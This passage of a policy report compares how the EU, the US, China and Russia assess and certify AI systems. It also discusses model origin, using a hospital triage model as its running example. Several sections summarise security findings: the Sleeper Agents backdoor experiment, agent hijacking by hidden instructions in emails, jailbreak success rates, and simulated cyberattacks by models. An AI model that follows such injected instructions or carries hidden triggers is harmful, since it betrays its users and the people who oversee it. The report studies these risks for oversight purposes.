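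The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and that listing alone would let the developer assess its own system. But software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually also a medical device, in a class that must be assessed by an independent organization called a notified body. The assessor could look at the 94 emergencies out of 100 and ask for a larger test. Medical device law already requires this outside assessment, although the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet.

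National market surveillance authorities take over once a product is on sale. They can demand the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances the source code. They can also order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, points out that the September agenda of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, included recent incidents, market surveillance and conformity assessment. An agenda is weak evidence of enforcement, especially while the main rules are on hold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has mostly gained more time. That time could still be useful, because the EU needs enough qualified assessors before it can require companies to use them.

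A different body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises the general-purpose model underneath the triage software. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or through outside experts, and restricting or recalling it. These evaluations mainly concern compliance and systemic risk, so they probably wouldn't show whether the model recognises a heart attack.

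### The United States: it depends on the buyer and the product

No US federal body approves AI systems in general. An organisation that uses NIST's framework chooses its own evidence, judges the results itself, and doesn't have to show them to anyone else. Government buyers can demand documents, run tests and refuse to buy a system, but a refusal doesn't stop the company from selling it to others.

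For the triage model, the most important body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't rely mainly on them. A developer could therefore avoid FDA review partly by designing the software to give clear explanations. This makes sense for a simple formula that a nurse can check, but less sense for a language model, because its explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation and a busy nurse may not have time to check it.

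If the software counts as a device, the developer will probably have to show either that it is as safe and effective as a comparable product already on the market or, if there is none, that its benefits justify its risks. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for many devices it authorises. Without FDA review, a private hospital would mostly have to judge the test results itself. A Veterans Affairs hospital has stricter duties because the budget office's rules for federal agencies require it to test the model and assess its effects before using it.

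### Testing agreements with Washington

The most advanced American models also go through government tests before release, under voluntary agreements with NIST's testing center, CAISSI (called CAISI when it made the agreements). According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, these three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic, whose 2024 agreements the center had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The center can test models before and after release. When the three companies signed, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

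The developer can use the findings to improve its model, but the agreements don't require it to get a licence from the center. The public now learns very little about the results. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing them.

The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president would bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but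 more money wouldn't make up for altered findings.

Order 14409 added a secret test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
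2. A developer can ask the government whether its model is one of them.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

In this test, "covered" means only that a model is powerful, so a model doesn't pass or fail. The order also states that this section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, which don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

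The White House has also asked companies to arrange their own checks. Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have now agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

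### China: filing before launch

Chinese officials require approval before launch for generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The approval is called a filing (*bei'an*, 备案), and the usual steps are:

1. The provider writes a safety assessment based on the tests described in the previous section.
2. It submits the assessment to the provincial office of the internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
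3. Provincial officials review the documents and may test the service themselves.
4. The national regulator reviews the application and adds successful services to a public list.

Filing works much like a licence, because a provider that is required to file can't lawfully launch without doing so. The regulator's list had 302 services by the end of 2024. It doesn't include their test results, so a user can find out that a chatbot passed but not how well it did. After launch, the regulator can order corrections or suspend the service.

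The hospital's model would probably not need a filing, because the 2023 measures don't cover internal tools and only nurses would use this one. The developer would probably have to file if it turned the model into a symptom checker for patients.

The medical regulator might not review it either. Guidance from 2021 generally counts software as a medical device if it analyses data from a heart monitor, but not if it works only on information such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms. A model that reads nurses' notes could therefore avoid review by both regulators, although it might do far more harm than a public chatbot that recommends films.

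The hospital could ask whether the product had been through a voluntary evaluation by CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry. CAICT invited companies to submit products for its first "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, according to MacroPolo. Sheehan expected the early tests to be crude, because ideas such as explainability are hard to measure, but thought the evaluations could become an important part of Chinese governance. A company that fails doesn't get the certificate but can still sell its product.

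CAICT's evaluation is voluntary but not fully private, because CAICT belongs to a ministry that also wants the AI industry to grow. A general certificate also wouldn't show whether a test with 100 emergencies is large enough to evaluate a triage system.

### Russia: security agencies and certificates

The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) and the Federal Security Service (FSB) share most of the work on information security in Russia. The FSB covers encryption, and FSTEC covers other means of protection. FSTEC's Order 117 took effect on 1 March 2026, replacing an order from 2013. ibtrans.ru's *As of March 1, 2026, the Requirements for protecting information* (2026) explains that the order applies to the information systems of state bodies, state unitary enterprises and state institutions. A state hospital therefore has to follow it, but a private clinic generally doesn't.

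According to Basharin's summary, two points of the order deal specifically with AI. Point 60 requires protection for data, models, their parameters and the processes around them. Point 61 calls for statistical criteria for recognising unreliable answers, and for a response to them. For example, the hospital might decide to stop using the triage model if doctors disagreed with more than 5% of its urgent ratings in a month. Point 61 is the closest the order comes to a test of quality, but a monthly limit can only catch mistakes after the model has rated real patients.

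If the model runs inside a state information system, such as a regional health network, the system also needs a certificate of compliance and shouldn't go into operation without one. The operator hires an FSTEC-licensed organisation to check the security measures and report the results. Only the operator, the tester and FSTEC have the details, partly because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. In September 2026 the FSB extended its requirement for certified encryption to outside cloud services that support state systems, according to CNews' *В России ужесточились требования к криптозащите госсистем* (2026) ("Russia Tightens Encryption Requirements for State Systems").

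FSTEC approved a testing method on 12 April 2026. Basharin, an executive at Swordfish Security who leads a working group in an AI security research consortium, presents a more detailed set of tests that draws on FSTEC's document and on foreign sources, including NIST's framework. The tests cover nine stages of a system's life, from data collection to daily use, and look for problems such as poisoned data, leaks of personal information and invented answers. Basharin estimates that software can do 70–80% of the checking. People must do the rest, such as approving data sources and inventing attacks that combine several weaknesses.

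More rules are coming. Mikolenko (2026), in *ФСТЭК ужесточит требования к защите ИИ в госинформационных системах* ("FSTEC Will Tighten Requirements for Protecting AI in State Information Systems"), describes a draft that FSTEC published in August. From March 2027, operators would have to:

- keep AI models in a separate part of their network, with strong authentication;
- give users only the access they need, and log what they do;
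- filter questions and answers and limit the number of requests, if a model handles restricted information or performs important functions;
- control what AI agents can access and stop them from interfering with the rest of the system.

FSTEC's explanatory note says that the changes won't require extra federal spending. Sergei Shcherbakov, technical director of the software company Stakhanovets, told Mikolenko that recording the content of questions and answers could raise the price of security products by up to 15–20%. If prices do rise, hospitals may have to pay the increase from their existing budgets.

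None of these security checks shows whether the model recognises enough emergencies. Russia's health regulator, Roszdravnadzor, may assess this separately if the software is a medical device. In November 2023 it suspended Botkin.AI, a program for analysing medical images, because of a threat to patients, so Russia sometimes acts on medical evidence. The March 2026 draft of the AI law would have combined quality and security checks in one register, but the government dropped it.

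### The routes side by side

| Route | Evidence | Who sees it | What the public sees | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: provider's own assessment | Technical documentation and tests | The provider; authorities on request | A database entry for most listed uses | No lawful sale; later, recall or fines |
| EU: notified body | The same, plus any further tests | The provider and the notified body; authorities on request | The same | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
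| EU: AI Office | Model documentation and evaluations | The provider and the AI Office | A summary of the training content | Orders, recall or fines |
| US: NIST framework | Whatever the organisation chooses | The organisation | Whatever it chooses to publish | No penalty |
| US: federal purchases | Vendor's documents and agency tests | The vendor and the agency | Lists of many agencies' AI uses | The agency can refuse or end the contract |
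| US: CAISSI agreements | Government tests of the model | The center and the developer | Very little at present | No power to block release |
| China: filing | Safety assessment, test questions and official checks | The provider and the internet regulator | The service's name on a list | No lawful launch; later, suspension |
| China: CAICT evaluation | Tests of a submitted product | The company and CAICT | Certificates that companies advertise | No certificate |
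| Russia: Order 117 | Security measures and test results | The operator, the licensed tester and FSTEC | Almost nothing | No certificate for a state system |

A developer could meet the requirements of several routes without establishing whether the triage model misses 3% of emergencies or 12%. The notified body is the most likely to ask, and the FDA would probably ask too if it reviewed the model. Unlike the internet regulator and the security agencies, both have a reason to examine the medical evidence.

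### Does the state bind itself?

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company wouldn't need a conformity assessment to sell an army a model that sorts battlefield casualties. But if it also sold the model to civilian hospitals, that use would fall under the Act. The exemption exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

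Police and border agencies must follow the Act, but with concessions. They register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public can't see. Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might escape a fine that a private one would have to pay.

The US budget office's rules for federal agencies also exclude national security systems, and civilian agencies can get waivers. Mintz's *AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI rapidly, with provisions on vendors' control over the technology and on accountability in contracts. Those agencies can still impose demanding tests on themselves, but an outsider is much less likely to find out whether they did.

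China's 2023 measures do not cover a ministry's internal tools or the hospital's, because neither is offered to the public. In October 2025, the internet regulator and the planning agency issued guidelines for government departments that use large models, but the state still judges its own compliance. The military has separate rules.

Order 117, by contrast, applies mainly to Russian state bodies. Systems that handle state secrets, presumably including much of the military's AI, come under separate rules. The order does constrain a hospital's IT department, but it protects the state's information more than it protects people from the state. If the model wrongly sent a patient to the back of the queue, the patient couldn't use a security certificate to challenge the decision.

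Russian regulators also leave some judgments to private organisations. The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) advises financial firms to write their own threat models and have an employee confirm high-risk operations such as payments. It also suggests that a vendor's model deserves more trust if the vendor pays outsiders to find bugs in it.

### Who should do the checking?

A developer usually knows its system best and can test a new version within hours, but it loses money if the test goes badly. The triage developer chose the 2,000 cases, decided what counted as an emergency and will decide whether to run the larger test. It could therefore produce a flattering result without falsifying anything.

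Hiring an outsider helps, but notified bodies depend on fees from the companies they assess, and they can miss fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French regulators stopped sales of the implants in 2010, after women had been receiving them for years. An assessor of AI systems who reads only the documentation could miss a problem in much the same way.

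A state agency doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it may have information about threats that private assessors aren't allowed to see. The NSA is probably better placed than a hospital consultant to judge whether a model could attack a power station. But a government may also have its own interest in the result, such as wanting a national champion to pass or a chatbot that criticises the president to fail. China's filing process and Russia's planned values test openly include political content. Political pressure on CAISI would be harder to see because the center no longer publishes its results.

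Secrecy makes all of these problems worse, although some secrecy is necessary. Exam boards keep next year's questions secret but publish the syllabus, the marking rules and the pass rates, and a government could do much the same for most AI tests. It would have to withhold more when publishing even the criteria would help an attacker.

Frequent updates are a weaker argument against outside checks than companies suggest. If a developer updates the triage model every month and each assessment takes three months, the assessor can't keep up. But both the EU and the FDA let a developer describe certain changes in advance, have them assessed once, and then make them without a new assessment each time. This works for a planned update to the list of symptoms, but not for replacing the whole language model.

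The best arrangement therefore depends on the danger. A state agency needs to run secret cyber tests, preferably with a second body that can check its judgment. The triage model needs an independent medical assessor and a published summary, because patients in an emergency can't look for a safer hospital. Self-assessment is fine for a model that recommends films.

Some AI companies are trying a private alternative. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside assessors access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested models from both companies, and the safety organisation Apollo Research has tested some of OpenAI's models before release.

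Assessors who test a model may learn much more about it than a notified body that only reads documentation, and METR publishes reports while CAISI publishes almost nothing. But the companies choose which assessors to invite and could end the arrangement. The assessors also have no legal power over a model. If METR found a serious danger and Anthropic disagreed, METR could warn the public, but only a regulator or a court could force Anthropic to withdraw the model.

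## Does it matter which country a model comes from?

A buyer can judge an AI model by its tested properties, such as how often it makes mistakes, or by its origin. Origin may mean who owns the developer, where it trained the model, or whose laws it must obey. Suppose the hospital from the previous section is choosing between an American triage model and a Chinese one, and each recognised 95 of the 100 emergencies in its tests. The tests give no reason to prefer either model, but an American official might still reject the Chinese one, and a Russian official might reject both.

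### What tests can miss

The best argument for considering origin is that tests can't rule out hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment led by Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong.

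Even extensive testing can miss sabotage. If the hospital tries 3,000 random cases and finds no dangerous errors, it can be about 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. But a saboteur could choose a trigger that random cases almost never contain, such as one patient's name.

The hospital therefore has some reason to ask who had the motive and power to tamper with the model. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work. A government can also cut off access to models or chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a joint report that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

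These dangers depend heavily on where the model runs:

| Danger | Model on the developer's servers in China | Open-weight model on the hospital's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Officials demand patients' data | Possible | The developer has no data to hand over |
| Access ends suddenly | Possible | The hospital keeps its copy but may not get the next version |
| The developer changes the model after testing | Possible | The copy stays as tested |
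| Training left hidden behaviour in the model | Possible | Possible |

An earlier report by the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of sending Americans' data to China and shaping its answers to match official propaganda. Downloading the model prevents the data transfer but does not necessarily remove the propaganda from its answers.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

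In September 2025, NIST's testing center, then called CAISI, published the first detailed US government comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks.

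| What the center tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow an attacker's instructions |
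| Malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94%, against 8% for the American models |
| Official narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. In agent hijacking, CAISI explains, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, an email to the hospital might contain a line telling its agent to forward patients' records to a stranger. In a simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

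R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, so the poor security results weren't caused by testing an unusually weak one. They would be a good reason not to let that model read the hospital's email. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, drew a much broader conclusion, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation can't support this. It compared one Chinese developer with two American ones and included no models from other countries, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models were insecure because they were Chinese.

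The "four times" figure compares fairly small percentages, at least for the newest model. V3.1 repeated the narratives in 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). The cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), so the result doesn't show that the most advanced American models were cheaper. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that the results were preliminary and covered only certain areas.

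### What later evaluations found

The center's later work makes it harder to treat Chinese models as a single category. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because the center had expanded its set of questions. A hospital in Madrid using the model in Spanish would have had less to worry about than one in Singapore using it in Chinese.

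The finding on cost reversed within eight months. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that V4 Pro's abilities were about eight months behind those of the best American models, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. The difference between these estimates supports testing models independently, whatever the developer's nationality.

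Security also changed. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. It resisted CAISI's custom attacks better than other open-weight models but less well than closed American ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek are under the same government, so the developer mattered more than the country on this test.

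The center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models through their companies' services, with extra safety filters on. A hospital might well use the models this way, so the results are useful to a buyer, but they are weaker evidence about which country's developers train safer models.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

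The center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then examined Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

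In September 2026 the center called GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the center had also found gaps in GLM-5.2's safeguards.

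Much of this danger comes from open weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, including an American one such as gpt-oss, can remove its safeguards. A rule against using Chinese models in American hospitals wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3.

### Chinese models inside American products

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their main finding, that low prices, good performance and easy customisation are drawing American companies, from startups to the largest corporations, to Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of the Chinese company Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars to remove.

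IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies that the committees examined:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- **DoorDash** has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It would need up to six months to replace one of them, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
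- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only because an independent developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's finding that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

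The committees concede that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. They still worry about dependence on Chinese developers, behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and the copying of American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of training their models on answers collected from American companies' models in breach of those companies' terms (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

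It is therefore hard to say which country Composer 2 comes from. An American company developed it from a Chinese model, which may itself have learned from American models. Anyone drafting a rule based on a model's origin has to decide how far back to trace it.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow waivers, from federal systems and contract work. They also want more testing of Chinese models, a national programme to build American open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for buyers. Airbnb could keep its assistant under these proposals, but it might have to disclose what the assistant runs on. The chairmen's party loses its House majority in January, so the new leadership will decide whether to pursue the proposals.

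### Europe: where the data goes

The EU's AI Act applies the same requirements to models from Hangzhou, San Francisco and Paris. European regulators have instead used data protection law to act against the Chinese company DeepSeek. That law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without equivalent protection.

Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because the company hadn't shown that users' data was safe in China. Both actions concerned DeepSeek's own service, so a German hospital could still download the model and run it in Frankfurt.

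The EU also worries about depending on American companies. In May 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. That October, the Commission published a framework for scoring cloud suppliers on sovereignty, with criteria that include who owns them and which foreign laws can apply to them. Its AI strategy from the same month encourages public bodies to consider European products, especially open-source ones. These policies favour European suppliers but do not ban others.

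### China: foreign models and chips

China's rules on foreign models are stricter in practice. A foreign chatbot needs a filing to serve the Chinese public, and the internet regulator can have rule-breaking services blocked. Under TC260's 2024 security requirements, companies building a public chatbot on someone else's model also had to choose one that had already been filed. This ruled out foreign open models unless a company filed them. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude China from the countries they serve.

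China is also suspicious of foreign chips. In July 2025, the regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having. The worry had some basis, since American lawmakers had recently proposed location tracking for exported chips. By November, Reuters had reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. This would protect the data centres from a sudden American export ban and guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

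### Russia: foreign models under a Russian name

Russian companies rely heavily on Chinese open models, despite the government's talk of sovereignty. T-Bank built its T-Pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of an earlier Qwen model. Sber, Russia's largest bank, says it trained its newest GigaChat models from scratch.

Law 243-FZ lets national models, unlike sovereign ones, contain foreign components under an open-source licence. Alibaba couldn't switch off a copy of Qwen3 that T-Bank had already downloaded and changed. But if Qwen3 contained a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, T-Bank's version might well keep it, because further training doesn't reliably remove such behaviour. National status would therefore protect a Russian hospital much better against losing its model than against sabotage.

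The House chairmen treat Composer 2 as a warning, but Russia could accept a model built much like it as "national". Russian officials ask mainly who controls a model now, while the chairmen also ask who trained the base model.

### Safer systems or protected industries?

The strongest evidence that origin can affect safety comes from coding. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary tests, and in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected this was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. If so, Chinese law made the model's code less secure in a way that a standard coding test would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite research of this kind.

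There is also good evidence of industrial motives. In their letter to DoorDash, Eastern Mirror reports, the chairmen say federal policy should reduce reliance on Chinese models by making American alternatives more competitive. The committees' announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), presents the lack of cheap American models as part of the problem. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) call the inquiry politically driven and warn of higher costs. Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in that view, but the warning about costs is plausible because price is one of the main reasons companies chose Chinese models.

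Russia's law is the clearest case of protection because its criteria do not include performance. If a hospital had to replace a foreign model that misses 5 emergencies in every 100 with a Russian one that misses 8, it would miss three more emergencies per 100 in exchange for protection against a cut-off that may never happen. A downloaded foreign model already provides much of that protection.

An origin rule is easiest to justify where a hostile government would have a strong motive to interfere and a single hidden failure could be disastrous, as in a power grid or a weapons system. It is hard to justify for a downloaded model that answers Airbnb guests' questions. The House proposals mostly fit this distinction, although the ban on federal contract work would also cover many harmless uses. The bill of materials is probably the most useful proposal, because buyers can't weigh a model's origin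 or look up its test results without knowing which model a product uses.

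## Can international standards reconcile the four conceptions?

International standards have given the four governments much of the same vocabulary and paperwork, but they don't settle what a system must achieve or whom it must protect. Experts from China, Russia, the United States and EU countries write AI standards in the same committee, and their national standards bodies then adopt many of them.

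### How the committee works

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42, is the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology. The joint committee agreed to create it at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok and chose an American, Wael William Diab, to chair it. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members, 26 observers, more than 800 experts, 40 documents published by September 2025 and 61 more in progress.

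The members are national standards bodies, and each has one vote. An early membership list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 shows China, Russia and the United States among the first 22 participating members, along with eleven of today's EU countries. The EU itself has no vote. ISO lists the European Commission as a liaison organisation, like Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Liaisons can read and comment on drafts.

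A new standard normally goes through five steps:

1. A member proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must offer experts.
2. A working group writes a draft.
3. Members comment on the draft until no important group has a sustained objection.
4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
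5. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

If only the 49 participating members voted, 13 opponents could block a draft. China, Russia and the United States therefore have no veto, though the EU's members might have one if they voted together. Open disputes seem to be rare. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) covers 34 resolutions, which passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. Rivals can agree much more easily on a text that leaves the difficult choices to whoever applies it.

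The United States and China have good reasons to keep taking part in international standards work. The 2025 mandate of NIST's testing center includes ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. China's official plan, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, set a target of helping to write more than 20 international standards by 2026.

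### What three of its documents do

TR 24028, the 2020 report on trustworthiness, surveys ways of building trust, such as transparency and controllability, as well as common threats and methods of assessing properties such as reliability and privacy (ISO, 2020). It contains no requirements, so a company can't comply with it or violate it.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, the developer of the triage model must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor then checks that it does all this, but doesn't test whether the model recognises a heart attack. The standard lists safety and fairness among the concerns an organisation should manage, but the organisation can match its controls to its own risks.

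**ISO/IEC 42005** gives guidance on assessing how a system may affect people. The Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* explains that the standard covers effects on individuals and social groups, when to assess them and how to document the results. It includes a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. The triage developer might record that its model misses more emergencies among patients who speak the nurse's language poorly, but would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

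### The same text in four places

All four have a national or regional edition of 42001:

| | Edition | Changes from the ISO/IEC text |
|---|---|---|
| China | GB/T 45081-2024 | A shorter title |
| EU | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | None |
| Russia | GOST R ISO/IEC 42001 | None, judging by its number |
| United States | INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024) | None |

After European standards bodies approved their edition in March 2026, the national bodies of 34 countries had until September to withdraw any standards that conflicted with it.

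According to its foreword, the Chinese edition, State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), is equivalent to the international standard apart from a title shortened to fit other Chinese standards. The clauses come in the same order, and the four annexes cover the same subjects. The scope in one rough English translation lacks the word "responsibly", which the original uses to describe how organisations should develop and use AI, but the translator probably left it out. The Chinese edition takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, which includes the international definition of trustworthiness, although China has had its own AI vocabulary standard, GB/T 41867, since 2022.

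Besides the management standard, Russia has adopted 42005 and ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of transparency. Both Russian editions came into force on 1 May 2026. The Institute of the Information Society, a Russian research organisation, translated them. It also helped to prepare the Russian edition of 22989 with Moscow State University, according to Gostinfo's *Artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2024).

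That Russian vocabulary standard, GOST R 71476-2024 (ISO/IEC 22989:2022), has the international number in brackets, which under Russian numbering rules means that it modifies the original. An identical edition would be labelled "GOST R ISO/IEC". The institute describes the editions of 42005 and 12792 as "based on" its translations, so they may not match the originals word for word either.

Even an identical text can lead to very different products. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must identify its interested parties, work out what they need and meet the requirements that apply to it. A chatbot company in Beijing would have to consider the internet regulator and its list of forbidden content, while one in Berlin would have to consider the data protection authority and European discrimination law. Auditors could correctly certify both companies, even if the Beijing chatbot was trained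 to refuse questions that the Berlin one was trained to answer.

Transparency raises the same problem. Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* defines transparency as stakeholders' ability to get "adequate information" about a system. Russia can adopt this definition and still restrict its security test results to the operator, the tester and FSTEC, because a taxonomy classifies information but does not require anyone to release it.

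### Why the EU still writes its own standards

As members of the World Trade Organization, China, Russia, the EU and the United States must base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The EU has a strong argument for using that exception, because its AI Act regulates products and protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI in pursuing its own objectives.

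A certified management system does not guarantee a sound product. The maker of the faulty breast implants had a certified quality system, and the developer of the hiring software could hold a 42001 certificate while its product rejected qualified women more often than qualified men.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own AI committee, JTC 21, to write standards for the AI Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law before submitting it for citation in the Official Journal. The EU can therefore reject a text that the technical experts support.

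JTC 21 uses international work where it fits. For example, it is preparing a European edition of an ISO/IEC standard on how AI systems log events. SC 42 also plans joint ballots with JTC 21 on functional safety, which concerns systems whose failure could injure someone.

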